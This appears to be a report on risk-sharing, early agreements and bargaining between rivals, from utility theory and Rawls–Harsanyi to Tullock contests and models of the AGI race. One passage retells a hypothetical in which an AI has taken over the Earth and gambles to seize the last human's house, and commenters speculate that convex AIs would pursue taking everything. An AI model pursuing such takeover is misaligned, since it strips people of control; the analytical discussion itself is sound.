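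Annie cannot take him that far, because the small total contains only 20 units. The best she can do is give Bob all of it. If she exchanged her last 2 units of the small total for 2 more units of the large one, she would still average 66, and Bob would value his side of the deal at 36.9 units instead of 35.5. Depending on how they bargained, contracts of this kind could leave Annie with an average of between 55 and 75 units.

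The economist Robert Wilson found in *A Pareto-Optimal Dividend Policy* (1967) that a group that shares its risks efficiently acts like a single individual whose risk preferences combine those of its members. In *The Theory of Syndicates* (1968), he showed how the members divide each small gain or loss. Each member's share is its *risk tolerance* divided by the sum of everyone's. Risk tolerance is higher the closer a member's utility curve is to a straight line. A member that values resources linearly has unlimited tolerance, so it takes on all of the group's risk for as long as it has resources left to lose.

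This affects how two powers in a race should write a treaty. Suppose the total will be either 1,000 units or 19,000, with equal chances, and that one power values resources linearly and the other logarithmically. The treaty could promise the logarithmic power 8% of the total, which would be 80 units or 1,520, or it could promise a flat 800. The linear power gives up 800 units on average either way. But the logarithmic power values the 8% share only as much as a guaranteed 349 units or so, so a treaty written in percentages would waste more than half of what the linear power gives up.

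### Trading small universes for large ones

Under the flat promise, the logarithmic power gets 80% of the small total and about 4% of the large one. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2014) proposed the same pattern for whole universes in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*. Values that always have a use for more resources would get more influence in large universes, and easily satisfied values would get more in small ones.

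Dai imagines two people, Tom and Eve, at a time when physics has not settled how much computation the universe could ever support. They think the limit is equally likely to be about 10¹²⁰ operations or vastly higher. Tom is a total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible to exist, however far in the future. Eve is an egoist who cares mostly about the near term. They agree that if the universe turns out to be small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns ($1 million), and if it is vast, Eve will give Tom $100,000.

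Tom is happy with terms that look lopsided because there is so much more to gain in a vast universe. Even a slightly better chance of a good future there is worth more to him than all of his money in a small one. Eve's money buys her the same things in either universe, so she comes out $450,000 ahead on average. The trade works even if neither of them is risk-averse, because Tom's money does more good, by his standards, in a vast universe than in a small one. This breaks the condition that both parties have the same use for resources.

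Dai then applies the idea to a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested that such a person imagine a parliament in which delegates for each theory bargain over what to do. Delegates who care about vast futures would have traded their votes in small universes for votes in large ones. Current cosmology suggests that our universe is one of the small ones, so delegates who care little about the far future should now control the person's parliament.

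That conclusion requires the delegates to honour a deal they would have made but never did, whereas Tom and Eve have an actual contract. Dai acknowledges in the comments that the decision theory this would require is unsettled. Another commenter doubts that the deal is needed, and argues that a donor who learned that the universe was vast would probably give more to long-term causes anyway because they now looked more valuable. In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may not be convinced by the original argument.

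### Parties that would rather gamble

Some parties might refuse to compromise at all. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, gives the example of an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and believes the brain's value grows with the square of its size. Like the convex rival in the 100-unit race, this agent values an even chance of getting all the matter it could reach twice as highly as a guaranteed half of it. Tomasik thinks agents like this are rare but that we should be wary of them.

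Such an agent would refuse an even split but accept any guaranteed share above about 71%, and a sufficiently risk-averse rival would gladly offer that much.

*All About Concave and Convex Agents* quotes a stronger version of the claim, that a convex AI will not want to cooperate at all, from a discussion of AIs that might cooperate across different universes without ever communicating. If we hold its average resources constant, a convex AI wants them to vary as much as possible. Nothing varies more than a chance of getting the whole universe and otherwise nothing, which is what the AI already has. But a deal can also raise the average. In the table, the logarithmic power can raise the convex power's average from 5,000.5 units to well over 7,071.

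The same post tells a story of two friends who do trade. Amicus has square-root utility and Vespasian has utility x². They are equally likely to end up with 10 pieces of gold each or 40 each. They agree that Vespasian will give Amicus 5 pieces if they are poor and that Amicus will give Vespasian 5 if they are rich. Each still averages 25 pieces. Amicus will have 15 or 35, which raises his certainty equivalent from 22.5 to about 24. Vespasian will have 5 or 45, which raises his from about 29 to 32.

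The friends can both gain without changing their average shares because their combined total varies. Vespasian takes on the risk that Amicus gives up, much as Annie does for Bob. In a race for a fixed prize, one side's gain is the other's loss, so neither side can reduce its own risk without reducing its rival's. A rival with convex utility prefers risk, so it would want a larger average share in return for giving it up.

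Two parties with convex utility can also gain from an early agreement if they would otherwise share the resources. Suppose two powers with utility x² expected a stalemate that left each with 5,000 units. Both would prefer to toss a coin for all 10,000, which each values as much as a certain 7,071 units or so. Lauzier, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal risk sharing, equilibria, and welfare with empirically realistic risk attitudes*, prove more generally that when risk-seeking parties divide a fixed total and can use a lottery, the efficient arrangements are exactly those in which one party takes everything. Any odds are efficient, so once the parties have agreed to gamble, they can bargain only over who gets the better chance. *Counter-monotonic Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Distortion Risk Measures* (2024) likewise finds that risk-seekers prefer such "jackpot" allocations.

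A race for a decisive advantage is already close to a winner-take-all lottery. The two powers with convex utility in the table could improve on it only by agreeing that the winner also takes the loser's last unit, which would be worth less than one unit to each of them.

A lottery might also settle a dispute between a convex party and a cautious one. In another story in *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an exponential AI has taken over the Earth except for one townhouse, where the last human lives with a bomb that could destroy the accessible universe. The AI's best plan for seizing the house has a 1 in 80 billion chance of working, and it tries anyway. One commenter suggests the human should have offered it a lottery with slightly better odds than the theft. The AI would get the house if it won, and would shut down and return the world if it lost. It should accept, since the house is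 worth almost any risk to it. Another commenter objects that the loser would have no reason to comply once the draw was over.

It is unclear how often anyone would face a party with convex utility. Lauzier and colleagues give the example of Nick Leeson, a derivatives dealer who kept gambling to recover his losses and ruined his employer, Barings Bank, in 1995. Some commenters on the post expect convex AIs to do the same, staking everything again and again until nearly all of them have nothing left. Others reply that a gamble usually needs someone to gamble against. An AI that was able to take everything would have no further bets to make, so a convex AI might concentrate on reaching that point.

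## What counts as risk aversion

So far, this report has treated a rival with linear utility as indifferent between a gamble over resources and getting the gamble's average for certain. The argument for the strict claim relied on this indifference, which holds only if the rival maximises expected utility. A rival that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can value every unit of resources equally and still prefer a sure share to a gamble with the same average.

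### Averse to risk in what?

A party can be risk-averse about one quantity, such as money, land or utility, and neutral about another. An expected-utility maximiser is always risk-neutral about utility. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two coin flips with payoffs in units of utility. One offers a gain of 10 or a loss of 1, and the other a gain of 1,000,010 or a loss of 1,000,001. Both average 4.5, so an expected-utility maximiser is indifferent between them, though almost no one else would be. If someone refuses the second flip because the loss would ruin them, the loss is worse for them than its stated utility. But if the stated utilities are correct and they still refuse, they are not maximising expected utility.

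The same is true of the powers with logarithmic utility. Each is indifferent between a sure utility of 2 and an even chance of 4 or 0. It is cautious about resources only because 100 units are enough for a utility of 2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for sure than toss a coin for two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other would enjoy the second cup as much as the first, but wants to be certain of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory represents both with a concave utility curve, even though the second drinker values the cups equally.

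Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, argue that the two motives can be separated even within expected utility theory. They imagine a second good and measure what money is worth to a person by how much of that good the person would swap for each sum, with no risk involved. If owning more of the good never changes which money gambles the person accepts, their utility curve combines a curve for the value of money with a curve for their attitude to pure risk. The second curve must be a straight line or have constant absolute risk aversion, which means that the person's caution about a gamble of a given size does not depend on how much they already have.

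On this account, two people who value money identically can accept different gambles, and a company that values every dollar of profit equally can still be cautious. An expected-utility maximiser is risk-averse only if its utility curve is concave, but the curve could be concave for reasons other than the diminishing value of resources.

### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Other theories leave the utility curve straight and change the decision rule. Quiggin's *A theory of anticipated utility* (1982) introduced *rank-dependent* utility, in which an outcome's weight depends on its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes. *The axiomatic basis of anticipated utility* (1994) corrected a minor flaw in Quiggin's axioms. In 1987, the economist Menahem Yaari proposed a version in which utility is linear and only the probabilities are adjusted. Alaoui and Penta quote a passage in which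 Yaari called risk aversion and the diminishing value of wealth "horses of different colors".

The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a related rule, *risk-weighted expected utility*, as a rational way to choose. For a gamble with two outcomes, the rule is

Value = u(worse) + r(p) × (u(better) − u(worse)),

where p is the chance of the better outcome and r(p) is the weight that the party gives to that chance. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious party might use r(p) = p², so that an 80% chance of doing better than the worst case counts for only 64%.

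If there are more than two outcomes, the party starts from the worst and adds each improvement multiplied by its own weight. *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Buchak 2017) gives the example of a worker who has a dull job worth 4 units of utility and is considering joining a start-up. The new job has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, just enough to justify the move. Under the p² rule, the worker values it at 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1, or about 3.1, and keeps the dull job.

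Suppose two rivals with linear utility use the p² rule in a race for 10,000 units, and the loser gets nothing. Each values an even chance of winning at 0.25 × 10,000, or 2,500 units. Both would therefore accept any split that gave each of them more than 2,500 units, and the surplus from agreeing is 5,000 units. So parties can gain from insuring each other even if their utility isn't concave.

An expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility would behave the same way in this race, because both kinds of party value a chance p of taking everything at p² of the prize. They differ when they already own a lot. Suppose each has 10,000 units and faces an even chance of winning 100 more. The square-root party values that chance at 49.9 units, almost the average of 50, because its utility curve is nearly straight over that range, while the party with the p² rule still values it at 25.

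Decision rules can also make a party with linear utility risk-seeking. If r(p) = √p, the party values an even chance of 10,000 units at about 7,071, as does the power with convex utility x². Two such rivals could not agree on a fixed split of the 10,000 units, because each would want at least 7,071.

These rules could matter for people with far-reaching moral aims, who may value resources linearly. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, argues that a theory of which outcomes are best does not settle how to choose between gambles. Someone might value every unit of a good equally and still take 30 units for sure over an even chance of 100 or nothing. A total utilitarian who chose this way would have a reason to split the prize early.

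The same caution can also lead to the disturbing conclusion that hastening extinction is the best option. In Pettigrew's model, the future could be long and happy or, much less probably, long and miserable. A sufficiently risk-averse decision rule gives the miserable future enough weight to produce this result. Pettigrew leaves open whether to blame the total utilitarian view of what is good, which the argument also relies on.

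### Plans that such a party would abandon

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely discussed objection to these rules is that they can make people inconsistent over time. Suppose a party with linear utility and the p² rule has an even chance of winning 100 units this year. If it loses, it can accept a settlement of 30 units or enter a second race with an even chance of 100 or nothing.

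After losing the first race, it would value the second at 25 units, so it would settle for 30. But before the first race, it prefers the plan to race again after a loss. Planning to settle gives it an even chance of 100 or 30 units, which it values at 30 + 0.25 × 70 = 47.5. Planning to race again gives it a 75% chance of 100 units, which it values at 0.75² × 100 = 56.25.

It would therefore pay up to 8.75 units today for a commitment never to settle. If it then lost the first race, it would pay up to 5 units to escape that commitment. An expected-utility maximiser with square-root utility would plan to settle and then settle.

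Buchak replies to the general charge of irrationality by saying that utilities and probabilities do not determine how a person should combine them. Averaging is one method, but a person may care more about how things go in the worse cases. Buchak still considers someone who never drives for fear of an accident unreasonable, though coherent.

A party that foresees its own change of mind can also choose the best plan it will actually follow, or bind itself to a better one. Once two rivals have signed an enforceable split, neither has a later choice to make. Waiting to sign also looks worse than signing now under the p² rule, at least in the earlier example where tomorrow's news leads to a split of 80–20 or 20–80. The party would value that prospect at 35 units, compared with 50 for an even split today.

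Many people break the rules of expected utility. In a problem devised by the economist Maurice Allais, most prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases the choice is whether to exchange an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million, so no utility curve can explain both preferences. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude from this and other evidence that people rarely act as expected-utility maximisers.

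### What small bets reveal about large ones

Economists often estimate people's risk aversion from small bets. Matthew Rabin's *calibration theorem* (2000) shows why these estimates can be misleading when applied to large stakes.

Suppose an expected-utility maximiser with a concave utility curve would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, however rich they were. The refusal means that their next $110 is worth less to them than their last $100. Since the curve is concave, their last $100 is worth at most 10/11 as much as their last $110. Each block of $110 is therefore worth less than 10/11 as much as the block below it.

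Let the block just below their current wealth be worth 1. The blocks above it, however many there are, are worth less than 10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + … in total, which equals 10. Going down, each block is worth more than 1.1 times the one above, so the first nine, or $990, are worth more than 13.5 in total. Losing $1,000 would therefore hurt this person more than any gain could help, and they would have to refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a billion.

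Hardly anyone is that cautious, so concave utility of wealth usually can't explain why someone would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Rabin suspected that people weigh losses more heavily than gains. Schechter (2006), in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*, reports a reply by the economists Cox and Sadiraj, who argue that the problem arises only if utility depends on total wealth rather than on income.

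Changing the decision rule can help in some cases. A person with linear utility who used the p² rule would refuse the small bet but would risk $1,000 for an even chance of winning anything over $3,000. However, Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general theories other than expected utility.

Someone who takes small gambles also won't necessarily take large ones. A person with logarithmic utility and $100,000 would accept an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would refuse it only if they had less than $1,100. But they would also refuse an even chance of losing $50,000 or gaining $99,000. A leader might be almost risk-neutral about everyday budgets and still be very reluctant to gamble on a decisive advantage.

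### Rawls against Harsanyi

Rawls and Harsanyi both asked what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance but reached different principles. Harsanyi's chooser maximises average utility. Rawls defends the *difference principle*, which favours the arrangement that is best for the worst-off. Economists usually represent it as *maximin*, the rule of picking the option with the best worst case.

Suppose a society has two positions. One arrangement gives them 100 and 25 units of resources, and the other gives them 50 each. A chooser who has an even chance of ending up in either position might evaluate the unequal arrangement in any of these ways:

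| Chooser | Sure amount as good as (100, 25) | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Linear utility, expected utility | 62.5 | (100, 25) |
| Square-root utility, expected utility | 56.25 | (100, 25) |
| Logarithmic utility, expected utility | 50 | Indifferent |
| Linear utility, p² rule | 43.75 | (50, 50) |
| Maximin | 25 | (50, 50) |

Preferring equality in this case does not require maximin. An expected-utility maximiser whose utility curve bends more sharply than a logarithm would also choose 50 each. Maximin is much more extreme, because it would favour 50 each even if the alternative were 49 and a million.

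Buchak identifies four points on which Rawls and Harsanyi disagree. The first is how much the chooser can know about other people's utilities. Harsanyi's chooser puts both positions on a common scale by imagining life in each, with the tastes of the person who holds it. If 100 and 25 were already utilities on that scale, Harsanyi's chooser would have to choose them over 50 and 50. Rawls doubts that such comparisons are possible, and his chooser needs to know only which position is worst.

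Rawls also objects that utilities measured from gambles reflect people's taste for gambling, which has no moral significance. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) answers that these utilities show how much people care about different goals. On this view, someone who pays $5 for a 1-in-1,000 chance of $1,000 must care at least 1,000 times as much about gaining $1,000 as about losing $5. But the person might simply like lotteries, if Alaoui and Penta are right that a utility curve also reflects an attitude to pure risk.

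Their second disagreement is about probabilities. Harsanyi gives the chooser an equal chance of each position, while Rawls rejects probabilities that have no evidence behind them. Harsanyi thinks people cannot avoid using such probabilities. Someone who chooses a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins over one that pays $100 if the candidate loses acts as if a win were at least 50% likely. A maximin chooser likewise acts as if the worst position were almost certain.

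The third point is the decision rule. Harsanyi describes a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid local job and an excellent job in Chicago. To take the Chicago job, they would have to fly, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, they should stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is. But Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insists that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and offers reasons for the fairness standard that do not rely on the rule for uncertain choices.

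Rawls and Harsanyi also disagree about which principle gives better answers. Harsanyi imagines two patients with pneumonia and only enough antibiotic to treat one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Harsanyi argues that the difference principle would give the drug to the cancer patient, though it would do far more good for the other. Moehler (2018), in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, traces the whole disagreement to different moral ideals, which are autonomy and reciprocity for Rawls and an impersonal point of view for Harsanyi.

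Buchak takes a position between the two, giving more weight to the worse-off but some weight to everyone. The argument starts from how people take risks for others. Suppose an acquaintance has a sore shoulder that could be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle much worse, while ice is safe but helps less. Buchak thinks you should choose ice unless a pulled muscle is very unlikely or you know your acquaintance would take the risk.

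Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* objects that extending this view to uncertain policies can lead to choices that every rational person affected would oppose. Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) rejects Buchak's assumption that people behind the veil should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Neither objection directly challenges the advice about the shoulder. If that advice also applies to governments, a government that doesn't know how much risk its citizens would accept has a reason to prefer a guaranteed share, even if its leaders enjoy a gamble.

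### Veils in the laboratory

In *Is the veil of ignorance only a concept about risk?* (2010), the economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch tested whether people choose equality behind the veil only because they dislike risk. An earlier version, Hörisch (2008), gives the details of the experiment.

Each of 167 students in Mannheim divided 12 units of money between two roles. The first role started with all the money, and the second received half of what the student transferred. Students could leave the split at 12–0, choose 8–2, or go as far as 4–4. Some knew they held the richer role. Others chose behind a veil, before a random draw gave them one role and another student the other. In a third version, students faced the same gamble alone, and nobody received the other role's money.

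Students who knew they held the richer role gave up an average of 1.6 units. The average was 3.5 behind the veil and 3.1 in the solitary gamble, so risk aversion could account for most of the increase from 1.6 to 3.5. Men transferred almost the same amount behind the veil as in the gamble (2.8 and 2.7 units), but women transferred more behind the veil (5.0 and 3.7), which Hörisch attributes to a preference for equality.

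Individual choices varied around these averages. Of the 131 students who made both decisions, 44% transferred the same amount in each, 35% transferred more behind the veil and 21% transferred less. Only 14% chose full equality behind the veil, as maximin requires, compared with 4% in the solitary gamble.

Students earned only about €16 on average, yet 68% of them gave up some expected money to reduce their risk when they gambled alone. Rabin's theorem gives reason not to predict from such caution how people would treat a vast prize. Even risk-neutral rivals could choose to split a prize because they prefer equality, but students may feel more warmly towards an anonymous classmate than governments do towards a rival.

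Support for maximin varies widely between experiments. Hörisch cites two with paid choices in which about 20% of people acted in line with it, and one in which 52% did. In a study with unpaid choices, 65% to 83% did. In another experiment, where groups had to agree on a principle, none chose to maximise the lowest income. The most popular choice was to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. *Decisions behind the veil*, a later experiment, also tested Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity and found wide support for it and for utilitarianism.

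*Veil of Ignorance Increases Utilitarian Moral Judgment* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2017) reports three experiments in which imagining such a veil made people more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Two of the experiments used the footbridge dilemma, in which pushing a man off a bridge would stop a trolley from killing five others. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the six would have a 5/6 chance of surviving if the man were pushed and a 1/6 chance if he weren't. Pushing him is the better bet whether or not a person is risk-averse, so this result is little evidence of how people would trade a higher average income against a safer one.

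## Costly fights and failed bargains as reasons for risk-neutral parties to agree early

Two risk-neutral rivals gain nothing from agreeing early to split a fixed prize if competing for it uses up no resources and they can still make any other useful exchange afterward at no cost. If either condition fails, they can have good reasons to agree early. Some of these reasons depend on the rivals not knowing who will win, while others only require them to agree before they have spent their resources.

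### What a fight costs

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why two sides that know a war will be costly don't settle beforehand. In his example, two players can divide $100 between them or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100, so a risk-neutral player values a fight at 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30. Both players prefer any split between 30–70 and 70–30 to a fight. The surplus from settling is $40, the combined cost of fighting.

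More generally, let p be the first side's chance of winning, and let c₁ and c₂ be the two sides' costs as shares of the prize. The first side will accept any share above p − c₁. The second side will let it have any share below p + c₂. The acceptable range therefore has a width of c₁ + c₂, whatever the odds. If the first player in the example had a 75% chance of winning, the range would run from $55 to $95, which is still $40 wide. (Above 80% it becomes narrower, because no player can get more than $100.)

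Fearon assumes that neither side is risk-seeking, and notes that risk aversion widens the bargaining range. Large enough losses from fighting can bring even risk-seeking parties to a deal. The table shows the surplus for two rivals with an even chance of winning a prize of 100 units, if a fight would destroy part of the prize and leave the loser with nothing.

| Units destroyed by a fight | Square-root utility | Linear utility | Convex utility (x²) |
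|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0 | −41 |
| 10 | 55 | 10 | −27 |
| 30 | 65 | 30 | 1 |
| 50 | 75 | 50 | 29 |

Risk-neutral rivals gain from a deal if a fight would destroy anything, while risk-seeking rivals with utility x² gain only if it would destroy more than about 29 units.

Both players in the $100 example would gain from settling even if they knew that the first would win. The first would still accept any settlement above $80, because fighting for the full $100 would cost it $20. But they have to settle before the fight to save its full cost. If each had already spent $15 of its $20, making peace would save only $10 in total.

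Because fighting is costly, the players could agree on a fixed split even if both were somewhat overconfident, as long as each put its own chance of winning below 70%. The prize doesn't have to be divisible either. Two risk-neutral rivals for a throne could toss a coin for it and avoid the cost of a war. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts, and points out that states can pay each other for territory, as the United States did for Louisiana and Alaska.

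### Contests that use up the prize

In many contests, each rival must allow for what the other will do when choosing how much to spend. In the standard model, named after Buchanan's co-author Gordon Tullock, each rival's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a rival that spends 30 units against 10 has a 75% chance. Neither rival gets its spending back.

Suppose two risk-neutral rivals compete for 100 units and each spends 10. Spending one more unit would raise a rival's chance of winning from 50% to 11/21, or about 52.4%. That adds 2.4 units to its expected winnings at a cost of 1, so each rival has a reason to spend more. This stops once both spend 25 units, when one more would add only 0.98 to a rival's expected winnings. Each still has an even chance of winning, and expects to net 50 − 25 = 25 units.

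The two rivals have therefore used up half the prize. *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* (Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris, 2022) gives a general formula in which n identical rivals who value the prize linearly together spend (n − 1)/n of it. Three rivals would spend two-thirds of the prize, and ten would spend 90%. Contests that reward small leads more sharply are more wasteful. If the higher spender always wins, two risk-neutral rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth, on average.

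If the two rivals agree early to split the prize evenly whoever wins, neither has any reason to spend. The surplus is 50 units, and acceptable splits range from 25–75 to 75–25. The surplus and range are the same for two rivals with square-root utility in a race that costs nothing.

A deal that favours the winner saves less than an equal split. If the winner will get 60 units and the loser 40, the rivals will still compete for the 20-unit difference and together spend 10 units doing so. Overconfident rivals like such terms because each expects to win.

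Agreeing early also saves resources when the rivals are unevenly matched. Suppose both know that each unit the first rival spends counts double. Each will then spend about 22 units, and the first will win two-thirds of the time. Together they waste about 44 units, compared with 50 when they are evenly matched. The first rival needs at least 44 units to agree to a deal, and the second needs at least 11.

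When the prize is very large, risk-neutral rivals may lose a larger share of it to the contest than risk-averse ones. In a version of the model in Dickson and colleagues, the rivals' utility is concave in the prize, while each unit of effort reduces utility by the same amount. If utility is the square root of the prize and each unit of effort reduces it by one, two rivals would together spend 5% of a 100-unit prize but only 0.5% of a 10,000-unit prize. Risk-neutral rivals would spend half of either. The percentages depend on how much utility each unit of effort takes away, but with concave utility of this kind, the share always falls as the prize grows.

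This could help explain why lobbyists spend so little compared with the value of the favours they seek, a puzzle economists call the Tullock paradox. Many real contestants spend much less than half the prize, which is a reason to be cautious about the prediction that rivals spend half. In laboratory contests over small prizes, however, people have spent more than the prize was worth.

### The race to build AGI

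In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of "doom". In the model, if total resources are fixed, having more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes doom more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

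Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. This reason for racing doesn't depend on whether the firm likes or dislikes risk.

Suppose two risk-neutral firms can race to build an AGI worth 100 units to whichever gets there first. If one or both race, there is a 40% chance of a catastrophe in which each firm loses 200 units and neither gets the prize. The table shows one firm's expected payoff.

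| | The other firm races | The other firm stays out |
|---|---|---|
| This firm races | −50 | −20 |
| This firm stays out | −80 | 0 |

A firm that expects its rival to race will race too, because −50 is better than −80. But both would do better if neither raced, so an agreement to stay out is worth 50 units to each. They would want this agreement even if they knew who would win, because a firm certain to win would still expect to lose 20 units.

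By agreeing early, the firms here mainly avoid a risk of catastrophe, whereas rivals in a Tullock contest save the resources they would have spent on winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar trap for AGI developers and calls the conditions that produce it the "suicide region". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also finds that competition leads firms to take excessive risks when they are risk-neutral and patient. If the risk is high compared with the profit from further progress, each firm wants to stop only if its rival stops.

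Splitting the profits evenly can slow such a race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm gets a larger share of the profits if its technology is ahead. With one set of illustrative values, competition can push development to a level of about 3.5 before both firms stop. If they split the profits evenly regardless of who was ahead, they would stop at about 1.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI labs during the dangerous period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab's payoff is linear in the prize. Going slower gives safety research more time to catch up, but a lab that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and a racing lab counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds. As a result, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that would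 remove 33 times as much danger as the labs would require if they chose one speed for all three.

In one version, a lottery decides which lab gets the prize, regardless of speed. Risk-neutral labs would behave the same way if they had agreed early to share the prize equally, so this version shows what such an agreement could achieve without a speed limit. The last column uses Gan's payoff formula, where 100% means the labs get the full prize immediately and without risk.

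| | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe | Value to the labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% | 24% |
| The prize does not depend on speed | 55 months | 12% | 77% |
| A common rule sets the speed | 69 months | 6% | 79% |

In the main scenario, sharing the prize would bring the labs most of the benefit of a common speed limit. That scenario is illustrative, not a forecast, and its 75% risk at full speed is an assumption taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that risk were 25%, removing the competition for the prize would close 69% of the gap between racing and a common rule, instead of over 90%. The model also ignores the labs' income from customers during the race and holds their spending on safety fixed.

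The two models differ on how much one firm can achieve by slowing down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy that competitors should respond to a convincing commitment to safety by slowing down too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partially, so one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all three labs.

AI developers describe a similar problem. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that companies and countries are under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too.

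### Bargains that fail once people know what they want

After a race, the winner and loser may still have things to trade. For example, the loser might own a factory that the winner could put to better use. The strict claim assumes they will always make such trades, but they may fail to if neither knows how much the factory is worth to the other.

Economists usually study this problem with one buyer and one seller of a single item. The item's value to each is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and each knows only their own value. Both are risk-neutral. Ideally they would trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, which is half the time. Those trades gain 1/3 on average, so ideal trading would be worth 1/6 on average, counting the cases with no trade.

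Suppose a buyer and a seller each write down a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Both have a reason to bluff. In an equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson described in 1983, the buyer offers two-thirds of their value plus 1/12, and the seller asks for two-thirds of their value plus 1/4. A buyer with a value of 0.8 therefore offers about 0.62, and a seller with a value of 0.6 asks for 0.65. They don't trade, although a trade would have created 0.2 units of value.

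With these strategies, the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, so they miss the 44% of worthwhile trades with the smallest gains. The average gain is 9/64 of a unit (about 0.141), compared with 0.167 if they made every worthwhile trade. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can do better if the traders already know their own values, can refuse to take part and get no outside subsidy.

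Traders need a reason to report their values honestly. If they make every worthwhile trade, a buyer with value b trades with probability b. To keep this buyer from claiming a lower value, the procedure must leave them b²/2 better off than a buyer with a value of 0. This averages 1/6 over all buyers. By the same reasoning, sellers must on average be 1/6 better off than a seller with a value of 1. These gains total 1/3, but trading creates only 1/6. The buyer with a value of 0 and the seller with a value of 1, who have nothing to gain from trading, must therefore lose 1/6 between them. If they know their values, whichever of them would lose will refuse to take part.

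They would agree, however, if they signed before learning their values. Kenneth Arrow, and separately Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, published a suitable contract in 1979, the *expected externality mechanism*. It charges or pays each person according to the average effect of their report on everyone else. In this example, the traders report their values b and s, and the item changes hands if b is higher. Whether or not it does, the buyer pays the seller

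1/4 + (b² − s²)/2.

With this payment, each trader does best by being honest if the other is. A buyer with value b expects to gain b²/2 − 1/12, which is negative for any value below about 0.41, so a buyer who learned their value was that low would want to back out. Before learning their values, though, each trader expects to gain 1/12 of a unit, so both are willing to sign. Together they get the full 1/6, about 19% more than they could get by waiting.

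This gain does come from ignorance, because the contract needs the consent of people who would refuse it if they knew their own values. They must not yet know what the item will be worth to them, but they may already know who will win the race. The gain disappears if everyone already knows that trade is worthwhile. For example, if buyers' values lay between 1 and 2 and sellers' between 0 and 1, both sides would always accept a fixed price of 1.

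Private information can also lead to fights. Fearon argues that states know more about their own strength and resolve than their rivals do, and have an incentive to exaggerate both to get better terms. Suppose that in the $100 example a fight would cost the second player either $5 or $40, with equal chances, and only that player knows which. The first player makes one final demand. The second player would always accept a demand for $55, but would accept a demand for $90 only if its cost is $40. If its cost is $5, it fights, and the fight is worth $30 to the first player. Demanding $90 therefore gives the first player an average of $60, so it chooses that demand and accepts an even chance of a fight that costs the two players $25 in total.

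If the players had bargained before the second player learned its costs, it would have expected $27.50 from a fight, so the first player could have asked for almost $72.50 without provoking one. The early deal would have saved $12.50 on average, and both players could have gained by sharing that saving. But a second player that later learned its costs were low would have regretted signing.

### Rules that known losers would block

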